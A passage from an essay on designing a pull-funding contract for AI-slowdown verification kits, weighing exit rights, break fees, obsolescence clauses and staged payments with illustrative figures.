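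If the free product really did pass the test, the firm promise would oblige the fund to pay $150 million for something it could get for nothing. The fund could instead pay the supplier $100 million not to make the kits, which would leave the supplier just as well off and save the fund up to $50 million. The donor would still have wasted most of its money, but the supplier would have been right to trust the promise.

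### The price of a firm promise

The fund can't redirect money in escrow when the evidence changes. By 2029 it might learn that training needs far less communication than before, so the 80-megabit limit no longer prevents much. The limit could also prove too strict for data centres that mainly produce video. Or governments might decide they don't need kits at all. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that American and Chinese inspectors could verify a slowdown by working inside the AI companies, with access to buildings and staff communications.

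The kits may also never be used for their main purpose, since *Plan A* estimates only a 5–20% chance that its plan, or something like it, will happen. A rough calculation suggests that the order could still be worthwhile. A rack of 72 recent chips costs around $3 million. If it lasts four years, leaving it switched off for one wastes about $750,000. Even a 5% chance of preventing that is worth $37,500, two and a half times the price of a kit. The assumption most likely to fail is that the kit will still work when the government needs it.

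The fund can protect itself with exit rights, but the supplier will account for them when deciding whether to invest. In the next table, a working kit has a 90% chance of payment if there are no exit rights, because the judge may make a mistake. The other probabilities are illustrative and independent. The last column shows the smallest payment, after manufacturing costs, that would persuade the supplier to start.

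| Exit right | Chance of full payment for a working kit | Smallest payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $58 million |
| Expiry date, with a 15% chance that a working kit is late | 77% | $68 million |
| Exit if a free substitute passes the test first (20% chance) | 72% | $72 million |
| Exit for any reason (40% chance) | 54% | $94 million |
| All three | 37% | $135 million |
| Exit for any reason, with a $40 million break fee | 54% | $67 million |

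The supplier would turn down the $100 million order if all three rights applied, but it would accept with only the expiry date and the substitute clause, which would leave it about a 61% chance of payment. Those two rights are the most worth having. The expiry date frees the money if nobody succeeds, and the substitute clause covers the most obvious way to waste it. Both depend on facts that an outsider can check. An unrestricted right to leave covers more surprises, but it also lets a donor leave because it has lost interest, and the supplier can't tell in advance which donors would do that. If the fund insists on that right, it should also offer the break fee.

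The contract needs a different clause for obsolescence, because a kit that meets an outdated standard would still pass. This clause could let the adjudicator tighten the traffic limit once, at least a year before the deadline, to no less than 20 megabits per second. The supplier would then know the hardest test it might face and could design for it from the start.

Staged payments give the fund some flexibility, and the supplier doesn't have to rely entirely on a payment years away. The Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Development Innovations* includes milestone payments among the standard forms of pull funding. Suppose the supplier spends $10 million on a prototype, which has a 70% chance of working, and another $10 million only if it works. Being able to stop after a failed prototype lowers the supplier's break-even belief that the fund will pay from 50% to about 40%.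 If the fund also pays $10 million of the promised $100 million once the prototype works, the supplier's break-even belief that it will pay the rest drops to about 25%.

In return, the fund accepts a 20% chance of paying $10 million for a prototype that never becomes a finished kit. That risk seems worth taking to have a supplier that can survive a bad year in the stock market. Most of the benefit disappears if the fund may also walk away after the first stage, because the supplier would then be spending its second $10 million relying on a promise the fund was free to break.
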